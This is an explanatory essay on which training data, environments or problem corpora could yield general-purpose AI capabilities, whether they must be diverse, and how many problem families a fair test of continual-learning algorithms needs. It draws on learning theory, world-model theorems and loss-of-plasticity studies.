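# What training data or problem sets could suffice for general-purpose AI capabilities, and whether they must be diverse

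## The two questions and the ideas they rest on

General-purpose capability in artificial intelligence (AI) is the ability to learn or solve many kinds of problems, including kinds that were not in a system's training. A program that masters the board game Go usually lacks this ability and can do nothing else, not even play draughts. A person can learn Go, then tax law, then carpentry, with the same brain. Researchers who want machines with this broader ability have to choose what to train them on. They have tried internet text, collections of video games, simulated worlds, and problems that AI systems generate for one another. They disagree about whether the training material has to be diverse.

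Debates on the subject often merge two questions. The training question is which data or problems would produce a general system. The testing question is which problems would let developers recognise a general learning algorithm and improve it. A *learning algorithm* is the procedure that turns experience into skill, as distinct from the skills it produces. The same algorithm can train one program to play Go and another to play chess, so it may be general even though each program is narrow. A *problem corpus* is the collection of tasks, data and environments that developers use for training or testing, such as a library of games together with the text of the web.

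François Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, explained why people tend to miss the difference between a skill and the ability to acquire it. A person has to learn chess to play it well, so an observer can safely infer that a good player has a general ability to learn. The inference fails for a chess program, because its skill came from the general ability of the researchers who wrote it. Chollet adds that developers can give a program high skill at a task with enough training data or built-in knowledge, so we may learn little about the algorithm from a high score.

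*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) addresses the two questions together. It introduced Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels, and concluded that diverse environments are essential to "train and evaluate" agents. Both claims may be true, but they need separate evidence, because a corpus can be suitable for training but not for testing, or the reverse. Internet text has trained very capable systems, and for that very reason it makes them hard to test. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), a speaker named Asawa points out that text training already covers much of the internet and many economically valuable activities, which leaves few tasks on which experience could still make a difference to such a model. Conversely, a corpus far too small to train a general system can still be useful for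 testing. *Measuring Sample Efficiency and Generalization in Reinforcement Learning Benchmarks* (2021) describes a Procgen competition whose organisers built four extra games and kept them back for judging. Those games can reveal when designers have tuned an algorithm to the 16 public ones.

### Learning, and what it learns from

An *environment* is a simulated or real world in which an agent can attempt tasks. It has rules, possible actions and feedback. CoinRun, one of the Procgen games, is an environment in which a character runs and jumps to reach a coin. Its levels form a *problem family*, a group of problems that share rules or hidden structure.

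Agents usually master such games by *reinforcement learning* (RL), training by trial and error on a reward signal. The CoinRun agent tries some moves, earns a reward if it touches the coin, and becomes more likely to repeat the moves that led there. Developers also use RL on language models, for instance with mathematics problems whose answers a computer can check. They first put the models through *pre-training*, the broadest stage. They feed a model billions or trillions of examples of text, pictures or audio in this stage, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A chatbot's underlying model, for example, learns to predict the next word of web pages before anyone trains it to answer questions.

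A *held-out problem* is one that developers keep out of training and development so that success on it shows generalization. An example is a CoinRun level that the agent has never played. Without held-out problems, developers can mistake memory for understanding. Cobbe and colleagues trained agents on a fixed sequence of levels, and in most games the agents became competent at the first several. When the researchers shuffled the levels, they found that the agents had learned almost nothing about the game in general.

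Solving a held-out problem is stronger evidence of general ability the less the problem resembles those in the training set. In *Witness*, Ning, Liu and colleagues (2026) built puzzle games in which a player draws a path across a grid under unstated rules. They used 22 games for training. Of the eight games in their validation set, four combined familiar rules in new ways and four relied on rules with no counterpart in training. Success on the second group is much better evidence of a general ability to work out rules.

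Their experiment also showed a gap between skill and learning within a single system. Claude Opus 5, a language model made by Anthropic, scored 59.9 on a scale that compares its number of moves with that of human players. When the researchers told it the rules, it scored 97.8. It could therefore play almost perfectly once it knew the rules, and most of the points it had lost came from having to discover them. The same help raised the score of a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 8.0 to 10.1, so that model struggled even when it had been told the rules.

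Whatever Opus 5 worked out during a game came from *in-context learning*, which is improvement from examples or experience in a model's input while its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets) stay unchanged. The software around the model kept its notes on the rules during each game and deleted them afterward. *Continual learning* is more demanding, because the learner must keep learning from a stream of experience during use without losing earlier skills or the ability to learn. A bookkeeper who learns each year's new tax rules and can still do long division is learning continually. This is hard for neural networks because new training tends to overwrite old skills, a failure called catastrophic forgetting. The news outlet Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn* that companies mostly work around this by mixing old information in with the new, or by attaching a small set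 of new weights to a model and leaving its existing weights unchanged.

The *inner loop* is learning within one lifetime or run, and the *outer loop* is the search that designs or selects the learner. When a child learns to talk, that learning is the inner loop, and the evolution that shaped the child's brain is the outer loop. *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* reserves the comparison with evolution for cases where the outer loop does the hard work of finding the inner algorithm, which excludes adjusting a few settings in code that people wrote.

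*Discovering General Reinforcement Learning Algorithms with Adversarial Environment Design* (2023) describes a small machine example in which an outer loop shaped an RL algorithm on simple grid worlds. The researchers then measured how well that algorithm learned four simplified Atari games. On three of the four games, results improved as the number of random grid worlds in the outer loop increased. The choice of worlds also mattered, since handcrafted ones gave better results than the same number of random ones on three of the four games.

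The problems used to evaluate the algorithm in that experiment also shaped it, and the same thing happens more slowly in ordinary research. Human developers act as an outer loop. They try a change, run it on a benchmark and keep it if the score rises, so over the years their algorithms come to fit their benchmarks. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, described a quicker version in a November 2025 conversation with Dwarkesh Patel (*Ilya Sutskever*). He said that companies have teams that keep producing new RL environments, and he suspects that these teams take inspiration, often inadvertently, from the tests on which they want the next model to look good. A narrow test set can therefore lead a field to develop narrow algorithms even if nobody trains on it.

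### Why 10,000 levels can be less diverse than 50 games

*Task diversity* is how much the problems in a corpus differ in the structure needed to solve them. A corpus of mazes, card games and bridge-building tasks is more diverse than a much larger corpus of mazes. Researchers do not always mean this by "diversity". *Quantifying the effects of environment and population diversity in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) uses "environment diversity" for the number of levels in training, and the gap between performance on old and new levels nearly closed at around 1,000 levels. Cobbe and colleagues needed up to 10,000 levels to close it in Procgen.

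The ten-thousandth level of CoinRun moves the platforms and changes the scenery, but the plan that solved the earlier levels (avoid the hazards, reach the coin) still works. Fifty games need something like fifty plans, provided that their rules differ and not just their appearance. An agent trained on all 10,000 levels has become robust within one problem family but has had no chance to learn how to approach another.

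Under Procgen's standard protocol, which *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) follows, researchers train a separate agent for each of the 16 games. Perfect results on every game would show that one learning algorithm works on all 16 families of levels, but each agent would still be specialized in one game.

In *Task diversity produces systematic transfer but inhibits continual reinforcement learning*, Seth, Shah and colleagues (2026) designed a simulated world called Banyan, where an agent must combine objects in the right order to make a goal object. They can separately vary the map, the objects, and the shape of the recipe, meaning which steps depend on which. An agent that knows the order of steps for one recipe shape can reuse it on a new map or with new objects, but a new shape requires a new order. More variety of any kind helped agents start a second set of tasks close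 to the level they had reached on the first. However, only more recipe shapes clearly improved their performance on the first set after they had moved on to the second.

Seth and colleagues count diversity this way. Each of their longest recipes contains shorter ones as sub-tasks, at six depths in all, so a corpus with 100 of the longest recipes holds 600 tasks, but they give its diversity as 100.

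No agreed formula measures how similar the items in an arbitrary corpus are, and there may not be one, because similarity depends partly on the learner. *Generalization through Diversity* (2023) notes that if two levels are very similar, training on one makes training on the other unnecessary. It estimates how similar two levels are given the agent's current way of playing, so the same two levels could be near-duplicates for one agent and different for another.

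### Easy paths and hard paths

Training on a corpus that rewards general ability will not necessarily produce general ability. In 2020 the AI researcher Richard Ngo separated two questions about an environment, given a kind of model that could in principle be general. The first is how far general systems outperform narrow ones there. The second is whether training can reach a general system through steps that are each an improvement.

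The second matters because of how neural networks learn. Training measures a network's error and adjusts the weights in whatever direction reduces it. Researchers picture this as moving downhill through a landscape where height represents error. A general system may be in the deepest valley, but training that only moves downhill can end up in a shallower one.

For example, suppose an environment sets 100 tasks worth one point each, and a network has room to memorise a separate trick for 90 of them. It could instead use that room for a general method that solves all 100. The method has three parts (say, a memory, a way to form hypotheses and a way to test them), and none of them earns a point until the other two are in place. Training picks up the tricks because each one earns a point immediately. Once the network has learned 90 tricks it is full, and any move towards the general method loses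 points. Training therefore never finds the general method, even though it would score highest in this environment.

If the number of tasks rises to 10,000 and there is still room for only 90 tricks, the general method's advantage grows from 10 points to 9,910, but its first two parts still earn nothing. A handful of tasks that reward memory on its own might help more than the 9,900 extra ones. Language may have posed this sort of problem for evolution, since words are of little use unless some individuals can speak and others can understand them. Ngo accepted that AI systems avoid this particular problem when they learn from text in which the language already exists.

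Ngo named two hypotheses, assuming training methods fairly similar to those of 2020 and models with little built-in knowledge. The *easy-paths hypothesis* is that in many environments, general systems dramatically outperform narrow ones and training can reach them by favourable paths. The *hard-paths hypothesis* is that such environments are rare, even among complex environments made up of many separate tasks. If the hard-paths hypothesis is right, variety alone does not guarantee a general system, because the environment also needs particular features, and developers may not know which.

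His main argument for taking hard paths seriously was that AI researchers had expected chess, Go and the strategy game StarCraft to require general intelligence, but narrow systems came to excel at all three. He also argued that the evolution of human intelligence is weak evidence for the opposite view, because only creatures whose environment produced intelligence can ask the question. He remained uncertain, and soon afterwards he agreed that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, was a reason to think the environment mattered less than he had supposed.

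One objection at the time was that environments weren't really what held the field back, since nobody had failed at Go because they lacked a good Go simulator. Ngo replied by asking whether researchers with 10,000 times the computing power and algorithms from ten years in the future would know what to train on to get much closer to general intelligence. If not, environments could become a bottleneck later. This is a good reply to the claim that environments never matter, but it leaves open how special they have to be.

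### Three possible answers

The most common answer to the training question is that diversity is necessary. In *First Principles of AGI Safety with Richard Ngo*, Ngo tells Daniel Filan that a system can rely on memorised rules of thumb in a narrow domain, but that a wide range of environments, long tasks or scarce data require something that can "get more out of less". If this is right, performance on held-out problem families should improve as developers add new families, and should barely change when they add levels to old ones. Even so, more diversity may not always be better. When Seth and colleagues trained agents on ten task collections in sequence, a little diversity helped the agents learn each new collection, but at high diversity their success on new tasks levelled off.

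Another possibility is that one rich source is enough. Text is the obvious candidate. Sutskever described it to Patel as the whole world "as projected by people onto text", and said that developers never had to choose their pre-training data because the answer was "everything". A single natural world might also be enough. *AI-GAs* (2019) takes Darwinian evolution as proof that a simple process can produce general intelligence. Another candidate is *self-play*, in which a system's opponents or problems come from copies of itself, as when DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess. But a single source can itself be diverse. Text contains recipes, proofs, quarrels and computer code, so its success could equally support the view that data must be diverse. To distinguish the two views, researchers have to hold the amount of data fixed and narrow what is in it.

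The remaining answer is that a better algorithm would make the corpus secondary. Patel suggested to Sutskever that perhaps developers should stop piling up environments and find an approach that learns from one environment and improves at something else. Sutskever answered by comparing two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does really well. Both men expected the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks current models resemble the first. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen also argues, in *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, that a strong mind needs a number of algorithmic ideas that evolution found and people mostly have not. Ngo instead thinks a system's ability to reason comes mainly from what it trained on, and that a cleverer algorithm with the same task might still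 fail to acquire it.

If the algorithm matters most, the training question is much less urgent, since any reasonable corpus would do, but the testing question becomes harder to avoid. In Benson-Tilsen's account, evolution had the advantages of a very rich search and a very rich feedback signal about which designs grow into strong minds. Developers looking for a better algorithm also need a signal of this kind, and one that comes from a single family of problems cannot distinguish an algorithm that can learn anything from one that only suits that family.

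## What mathematical theory says about learning from many tasks

Strictly speaking, no algorithm can learn everything. David Wolpert proved a version of this in 1996. He showed that if every logically possible problem counts equally, all learning algorithms perform equally well on average on cases they have not seen. In 1997 he and William Macready extended the result to search and optimisation. Researchers call these results the *no-free-lunch theorems*.

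A small example shows why. Suppose a problem consists of three inputs, each labeled 0 or 1, so there are eight possible problems. A learner sees the first two labels and has to predict the third. One learner, Repeat, predicts that the third label is the same as the second, and another, Switch, predicts the opposite.

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Input 3 | Repeat | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
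| 0 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | right | wrong |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | wrong | right |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | right | wrong |

Each learner is right four times out of eight. No learner could do better, because whatever the first two labels are, the third is 0 in one problem and 1 in another.

Now suppose the world never contains the two problems in which the label changes twice (0, 1, 0 and 1, 0, 1). Of the six that remain, Repeat gets four right and Switch gets two. Repeat is the better learner because its built-in assumption, or *inductive bias*, happens to fit this world.

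*The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that real problems are like this second case. The *Kolmogorov complexity* of some data is the length of the shortest program that outputs it. A million alternating zeros and ones have low complexity because a one-line program can print them. Most data have no such shortcut, and there are so few short programs that fewer than one string in a thousand can be compressed by more than ten bits. An average over all possible problems is therefore mostly an average over noise. The problems people care about have a lot of structure, and the paper argues that neural networks are biased towards that kind of structure. It also points out that a general preference for simple answers is enough to learn from simple data.

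So the theorems rule out a kind of generality that nobody needs. But they do mean that a system can be general only over some class of problems, and that a corpus is useful only if it shares structure with that class.

### A test made of every computable environment

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, chose the broadest class they could and wrote down a score for it:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

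Here π is the agent's rule for choosing actions given everything that has happened so far. E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, with the total reward in each capped at 1. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in environment μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, which is the length in bits of the shortest program for it, so the weight 2^(−K(μ)) halves with every extra bit. An environment whose shortest program is 10 bits long has a weight of 1/1,024, and one that needs 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. The weighted total of the expected rewards, Υ, is the agent's universal intelligence.

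Nobody tells the agent which environment it is in, so it can score well only by learning as it goes. A program that can only play Go would earn almost no reward.

However, nobody can calculate the score. Establishing K(μ) requires checking that no shorter program produces the same environment. Some shorter programs run for a very long time and others never stop, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which is which. A computer can keep improving its estimate, but there is no way to determine how close the estimate is. Legg and Veness (2011) therefore describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable" and offer a practical approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*.

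The score also depends on the *reference machine*, which is in effect the programming language used to write the programs. Any general-purpose language can imitate any other through a translator, so changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits. But a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Someone could design a language in which chess has a one-bit code. Chess would then have a weight of one half, and a narrow chess program would count as highly intelligent.

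Even when people agree on a language, they can dispute the weights. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments, but rejects Legg and Hutter's appeal to Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. An employer, for example, would choose different weights from Legg and Hutter's. If the shortest program for a simulated office is 10,000 bits long, an agent that is hopeless at office work loses almost nothing from its score under their weights, unless the same weakness also shows up in much simpler environments.

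The formula fully describes an ideal corpus but is impractical. Researchers have borrowed the idea, though, by training transformers on the output of random programs.

### How related tasks share the cost of learning

Other theorists have asked how much a learner gains when its tasks have something in common. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) gives the example of handwriting, where telling the letter A from other characters is one task and doing the same for B is another. If a learner discovers how to correct for small rotations and changes of size, all of these tasks become easier.

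In Baxter's neural-network version, the early layers compute features that all the tasks share, and each task has its own small final layer that combines them. Let *a* be the number of examples needed to learn one task when the right features are already known. Let *b* stand for the complexity of the set of possible features among which the learner has to choose. If the learner trains on *n* tasks together, the number of examples it needs for each is of the order of

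a + b/n

The examples needed to learn the features are spread across the tasks, but each task needs its own examples to learn its final layer. If a = 10 and b = 10,000, a single task needs 10,010 examples, ignoring constants. With 100 tasks, each needs only 110, for a total of 11,000, about a tenth more than one task needs alone.

How much joint training reduces the number of examples needed per task depends on the relative sizes of a and b. If a = 10,000 and b = 10, a task learned alone needs 10,010 examples, and training on 100 tasks together reduces this by only about ten per task. Baxter notes that the gain can range from nothing to an n-fold reduction.

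The figure of 110 applies only to the 100 training tasks. Baxter's theorem guarantees that the features will also work for new tasks if the number of training tasks is of the order of *b*, which here means 10,000. Each would need about 11 examples, and a new task would then need about 10. This is an upper bound, so fewer tasks may be enough in practice. In an experiment Baxter describes, a measure of visual similarity trained on 400 Japanese characters worked when he applied it unchanged to 2,600 others. But the theorem does not guarantee that features learned from a million examples of one task will work for new tasks, since they are likely to be specific to that task.

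The guarantee covers only the average error on new tasks drawn at random from the same source as the training tasks. If the best rule available with the learned features has an average error of 5 percent across tasks, up to a tenth of the tasks could still have an error of 50 percent or more. A learner could therefore meet the guarantee while failing completely at some rare kind of problem. The set of possible features must also contain good ones. Someone still has to choose that set, and the no-free-lunch theorems apply to the choice.

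Baxter also cautions in *Theoretical Models of Learning to Learn*, a chapter that went online in 2020, that these are models of supervised learning, in which every example comes with the right answer. We can learn little from them about reinforcement learning, where an agent's own actions determine what it sees.

### When a thousand tasks are worth less than two

Baxter assumed that tasks are drawn at random. In *On the Theory of Transfer Learning*, Tripuraneni, Jordan and Jin (2020) replaced that assumption with an explicit condition on how diverse the tasks are.

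Imagine a system that predicts facts about houses, whose shared features reduce the raw data on each house to two numbers, one for size and one for location. The answer to each task is a weighted sum of the two. Heating cost depends only on size, so its weights are (1, 0). Commuting time depends only on location, so its weights are (0, 1). If developers train the system only on heating cost, cleaning time and the amount of paint needed, it can discard all information about location and still do perfectly on these tasks. It would then be useless for predicting commuting time, and adding more tasks about size would not reveal the problem.

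Tripuraneni and colleagues express this with a number, ν (the Greek letter nu). They consider every set of features that the learner might learn in place of the true one. Each set causes some average extra error on the training tasks and some worst-case extra error on new tasks. The training tasks have diversity ν if, for every set, the worst-case extra error on new tasks is at most the average extra error on the training tasks divided by ν, plus a small allowance. With ν = 0.5, features that add one point of error in training can add at most two points on a new task. With ν = 0.01, they can add up to a hundred points.

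When the tasks are weighted sums, as in the house example, ν is proportional to the average squared weight in the direction the tasks use least. For simplicity, the values below use that average as ν.

| Training tasks | ν |
|---|---|
| 1,000 tasks with weights (1, 0) | 0 |
| The same 1,000 tasks, plus one with weights (0, 1) | about 0.001 |
| 500 tasks with weights (1, 0.1) and 500 with weights (1, −0.1) | 0.01 |
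| One task with weights (1, 0) and one with weights (0, 1) | 0.5 |

Two tasks that differ completely are worth more than a thousand near-copies, and a single unusual task makes little difference if a thousand ordinary ones outweigh it. We can see how much this matters from the bound on the error in a new task, which is roughly

(1/ν) × √((C(H) + t × C(F)) / (n × t)) + √(C(F) / m)

C(H) is the complexity of the shared features, and C(F) is the complexity of each task's own part. *t* is the number of training tasks, *n* is the number of examples for each, and *m* is the number of examples of the new task. Low diversity multiplies the first term directly, while extra training data reduces it only through a square root. Developers would need at least 2,500 times as many training examples to get the same guarantee from the thousand near-copies in the third row as from the two tasks in the last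 row.

Whether the training tasks are diverse in this sense depends on the new tasks. If a company will only ask about heating, cleaning and paint, the thousand size tasks are diverse enough. The theory assumes that the features needed for a new task are among those the training tasks share, so it doesn't cover a task that depends on the age of the house if age is not one of those features. It also assumes that inputs come from the same distribution in every task and that the learner finds the best fit to its training data.

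### Reaching beyond the training tasks

More recent studies have tested how far a learner can generalize beyond its training tasks. *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?* (2025) reports an experiment on 480 transformers. Each task corresponds to a direction in space, and the training tasks all lie within a certain angle of a central direction. The researchers varied this angle from 15 to 180 degrees and the number of tasks from 4 to 2,048, then tested the models on tasks 175 degrees from the central direction, almost opposite it.

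Models trained on many tasks within a narrow angle could handle new tasks within that angle but failed at 175 degrees. Once the training angle reached about 120 degrees, models trained on enough tasks also succeeded at 175 degrees, and making the networks deeper did not change this threshold. Models trained on too few tasks did badly everywhere, so the number of tasks and their spread mattered separately. The models also needed a much wider range of tasks than the house example would suggest, since enough directions within a narrow cone already span the whole space in the algebraic sense.

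*The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning* (2026) proves two more encouraging results for tasks that lie in several low-dimensional subspaces (lines or planes within a larger space). First, diversity can speed up training, because the model learns what the tasks have in common and then picks up their differences much more quickly. Second, a model can generalize to regions where the training distribution has zero probability, such as the diagonal when every training task lies along one of two axes. The researchers found the same patterns in experiments with transformers such as GPT-2.

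The largest gains come from tasks built out of reusable steps. Suppose a task has T steps and each step has D options, which gives D^T possible tasks. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that a learner can generalize to all of them after training on about D tasks, up to logarithmic factors. With ten options and five steps, there are 100,000 tasks. If we pick 60 of them at random, there is a more than 90 percent chance that every option appears at every step, in which case the remaining tasks contain no new parts. The theorem assumes that the learner can identify the parts from data and receives a few demonstrations of each new task.

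That is a good reason to expect a learner to generalize widely from a modest corpus, provided that the world is compositional and the corpus contains the parts. This reasoning applies much better to the *Witness* puzzles that combine familiar rules in new ways than to those whose rules have no counterpart in training. To solve the latter, a learner must be able to discover new parts, and none of these theorems gives conditions under which it would learn to do this.

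### What a successful agent must know about its world

Researchers at Google DeepMind assume that an agent can already cope with many situations, and work out what it must have learned.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, study agents whose surroundings change. One example is a doctor who has to make good decisions, without trial and error, after moving to a ward where the patients have already had a treatment. Richens and Everitt prove that an agent whose decisions stay close to the best possible across a large enough set of such changes must have learned an approximate *causal model*, meaning a model of which variables influence which others and how strongly. The closer the decisions are to the best possible, the more accurate the model has to be.

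The proof finds the points at which the agent changes its guess. Suppose an agent has to guess whether a patient is ill, and we want to know what proportion of patients it assumes are ill. We tell it that a random fraction of all the patients has been cured, and we gradually raise that fraction. A good agent switches its guess from "ill" to "well" when the proportion still ill falls below one half. If it switches when the fraction cured reaches 37.5 percent, it must have assumed that 80 percent were ill originally, because 62.5 percent of 80 percent is one half. With enough such questions, Richens and Everitt can reconstruct the whole causal model from the agent's choices.

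The theorem's assumptions are demanding. The agent must cope with changes to every variable in the environment, and its decisions must not affect that environment, which allows for a diagnosis or a forecast but rules out a game of chess. The theorem also assumes that the agent knows what has changed, but this makes the result stronger, since an agent that copes without being told must know at least as much.

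Records of symptoms and diseases can show that the two go together, but the result implies that, in general, they cannot show which causes the other, however many records there are. To work that out, a learner must also see data from changed conditions or start with correct extra assumptions.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove a similar theorem in *General agents contain world models*, about agents that pursue many goals in one environment. Their agent does act on its surroundings, and its goals can be sequences of up to *n* steps. They again infer what the agent knows from its choices. Suppose the agent has to press a button 100 times, and the button sometimes lights a lamp. Before starting, the agent must commit to making the lamp light either at most *k* times or more than *k* times. If the agent changes its choice when *k* is around 30, it must have learned that the button works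 about 30 percent of the time.

Let *p* be the true probability of some transition, such as the lamp lighting. Let δ be the agent's failure rate relative to the best possible agent. The estimate that the researchers recover from the agent's choices is then wrong by at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For p = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.11 when the agent can handle goals of 51 steps, and about 0.011 when it can handle goals of 5,001 steps. An agent that can handle very long goals must therefore have an accurate model of its world, even if it often fails. But Richens and colleagues prove that an agent that cares only about the immediate result of its next action can be optimal without its choices revealing anything about the transition probabilities.

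They assume an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, in which the rules never change and every state can be reached from every other. They also assume that the agent's choices are not random. When they tested the method on an artificial world with 20 states and five actions, it recovered accurate models even from agents that failed completely at some goals, as long as the agents performed well on average.

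Two papers relax these conditions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and cannot see everything, and reduces the number of goals they have to master. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) requires good performance only on average, and shows that agents that cannot see everything also need a form of memory.

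These theorems offer some support for a small but well-chosen corpus. Richens and colleagues use only simple either-or goals in their proof, and conclude that some sets of simple tasks force an agent to learn enough, in principle, to do any task in the same environment. But Nayebi's analysis shows that an agent has to learn only the distinctions that its tasks test. If no goal depends on the colour of the lamp, an agent can succeed at all of them without representing colour.

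Richens and colleagues show that an agent can pursue any goal in a fixed world without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs this knowledge to adapt when the world changes. Giving an agent many goals in one simulator is therefore a weaker test of understanding than changing how the simulator works.

### What the theorems leave undecided

None of this work shows that a particular corpus will produce a general system. The world-model theorems assume an agent that already succeeds. Richens and Everitt acknowledge that rewarding an agent across many environments gives it an incentive to learn a causal model but doesn't guarantee that it will. The theorems on shared features assume that the learner finds the best fit to its training data, so they don't address Ngo's question of whether training can reach a general solution through steps that are each an improvement.

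The quantities in the formulas are also hard to measure outside toy problems. To calculate ν for a collection of web pages, developers would have to know the true features that underlie every task in it and the features that future tasks will need. So the mathematics explains why near-copies add little, but developers can't use it to certify that a given library of games or documents is diverse enough.

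The theory also doesn't settle whether one rich source could suffice. These results depend on which features, parts or transitions the tasks involve, not on how many sources the tasks come from.

The largest gap in the theory is continual learning. Baxter assumes that tasks come from a fixed distribution, and Richens and colleagues assume that the rules of the environment never change. These assumptions may not hold for a system in use, and none of these bounds includes a term for forgetting.

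## How a continual-learning algorithm can be judged

No theorem identifies a good continual-learning algorithm, so developers try many variants and keep the ones that score well. But a variant can score well either because it is good at learning or because it relies on a trick that happens to suit the test problems.

Suppose two variants of a continual-learning algorithm are tested on a long series of mazes. One works out the rules of whatever game it is playing. The other stores every dead end it has met and avoids any corridor that looks similar. Both may get excellent scores, even after a thousand more mazes, because the second variant's method works on mazes in general. Adding a card game to the test would reveal the difference, since a card game has no dead ends to store.

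This is the case for testing on several problem families. Developers also have to hold those families out, because if they tune their variants on both mazes and card games they can end up with one trick for each. (Natural selection judges learners by results too, over a much longer and more varied series of problems.)

The argument is only about testing. An algorithm that had passed tests on a thousand families might then learn everything it needs from a single stream of experience.

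### How many families a fair test needs

A standard result in statistics gives a rough answer. Suppose developers test N variants on k problem families, picked at random from all the families that matter to them, and score each variant from 0 to 1 on each family. A variant's measured score is its average on those k families. Its true score is the average it would get over all the families that matter. Wassily Hoeffding proved in 1963 that the chance of one variant's measured score being off by more than ε (epsilon) is at most 2e^(−2kε²). With N variants, the chance that at least one is off by that much is at most N times as large. If we set this chance to d and solve for ε, we get the margin of error:

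√(ln(2N/d) / (2k))

With a probability of at least 1 − d, every variant's measured score is within this margin of its true score. For 1,000 variants and d = 0.05, the margins are:

| Problem families in the test (k) | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.23 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 |

A margin of 0.73 makes a test nearly useless, since a variant that scores 0.9 might have a true score of 0.17. With 1,000 families, the true score of that variant would be at least about 0.83.

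The formula covers the worst case, but luck can easily mislead developers in practice. If all 1,000 variants were worthless and passed or failed each family by coin toss, there would be a 62 percent chance that at least one variant passed all the families in a test with ten. In a test with 1,000 families, the luckiest variant would pass only about 55 percent of them. Passing all ten families would be impressive for a variant picked in advance, since it would happen by luck only once in 1,024 tries, but much less impressive for the best of 1,000 variants.

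Testing more variants widens the margin only slightly. With 1,000 families, going from a thousand variants to a million widens it from 0.07 to 0.09. Adding families narrows the margin slowly, since halving it takes four times as many. Ten games with 10,000 levels each still give k = 10, because extra levels only make the estimate of a variant's performance on those ten games more precise.

All of this assumes that the families are drawn independently from the target distribution, the full range of problems the algorithm will face in use. That is rarely true. Nobody has a list of those problems, so researchers pick ones that run quickly on a computer and have clear scores. Games and coding exercises therefore appear far more often than childcare. Families also tend to resemble each other, so fifty games by the same designers may provide only as much evidence as a handful of independent ones.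 Developers also look at the results of one round before they design the next, whereas the formula assumes that the test scores did not influence the variants.

The target distribution can also change. *Prospective Learning* (2022), by a group called the Future Learning Collective, points out that a learner's designers don't know what data it will meet, so they need one that works on whatever arrives. The group calls the usual assumption of a fixed distribution "grossly inadequate" for many real problems. One of its examples is a self-driving car whose vision system was trained in cities and failed to recognise a tractor trailer crossing a country road. The margin of 0.07 is therefore a best case, even for a test with 1,000 families.

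### A flaw that took thousands of tasks to expose

In the 2010s, researchers usually tested continual learning by turning a collection of labelled images into a sequence of tasks. In a split test, a network learns to tell handwritten 0s from 1s, then 2s from 3s, and so on up to 9. In a permuted test, it classifies all ten digits in every task, but each task scrambles the pixels in a new fixed pattern. Researchers then retest the network on the earlier tasks to see how much it has forgotten.

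These are reasonable tests of forgetting, but they leave out a lot. According to AI Engineer's summary of Asawa's talk, such tests may not require a system to learn from few examples, and remembering old material doesn't show that experience improves later performance. In the permuted test, a learner can reuse little from earlier tasks even in principle, because scrambling the pixels destroys the shapes that the tasks had in common. Both tests also stay within one problem family, and the split test has only five tasks.

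Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) ran a much longer sequence of tasks in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*. They used 1,000 categories from ImageNet, a collection of millions of labelled photographs. Each task was to tell apart a different pair of categories, such as cats and houses, from about half a million possible pairs. After training the network on each task, they tested it on new photographs from the same two categories. The tasks do not get harder over the sequence, so a fall in accuracy means the network has become worse at learning.

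On early tasks, networks classified up to 88 percent of the test photographs correctly. By the 2,000th task, they did about as well as a linear network, a much simpler model that only weighs and adds up its inputs, and some did worse. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (Dohare, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reported a fall from 89 to 77 percent on tasks where guessing would score 50. The researchers call this difficulty in learning new tasks *loss of plasticity*. It is different from catastrophic forgetting because the networks did not have to remember the old photographs.

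Dohare and colleagues found the same problem in two other settings. In one, a network learned five categories of image, then ten, and so on up to 100. At first, its earlier training helped it do better than a network trained from scratch on the same categories. After 40 categories it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5 percent lower. In the other setting, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk by RL while the friction of the floor changed every two million steps. It walked well until the first change and then kept getting worse. Even when the friction never changed, the robot's performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps it was failing in every attempt.

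*A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) examined the problem further in agents that learn only from their own latest behaviour.

The remedy that worked best for Dohare and colleagues was *continual backpropagation*, which trains the network in the standard way but keeps resetting a tiny fraction of its least-used units to random values. A penalty on large weights also helped, and with it the image network was still improving after 5,000 tasks.

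These results complicate the case for diversity. All the photograph tasks belong to one problem family, and the robot on the unchanging floor had only one task. The tests revealed the flaw because they were long, and a varied test with ten tasks would probably not have revealed it. A single narrow test can therefore rule an algorithm out. The argument for testing on many problem families applies when developers want to conclude that an algorithm is good.

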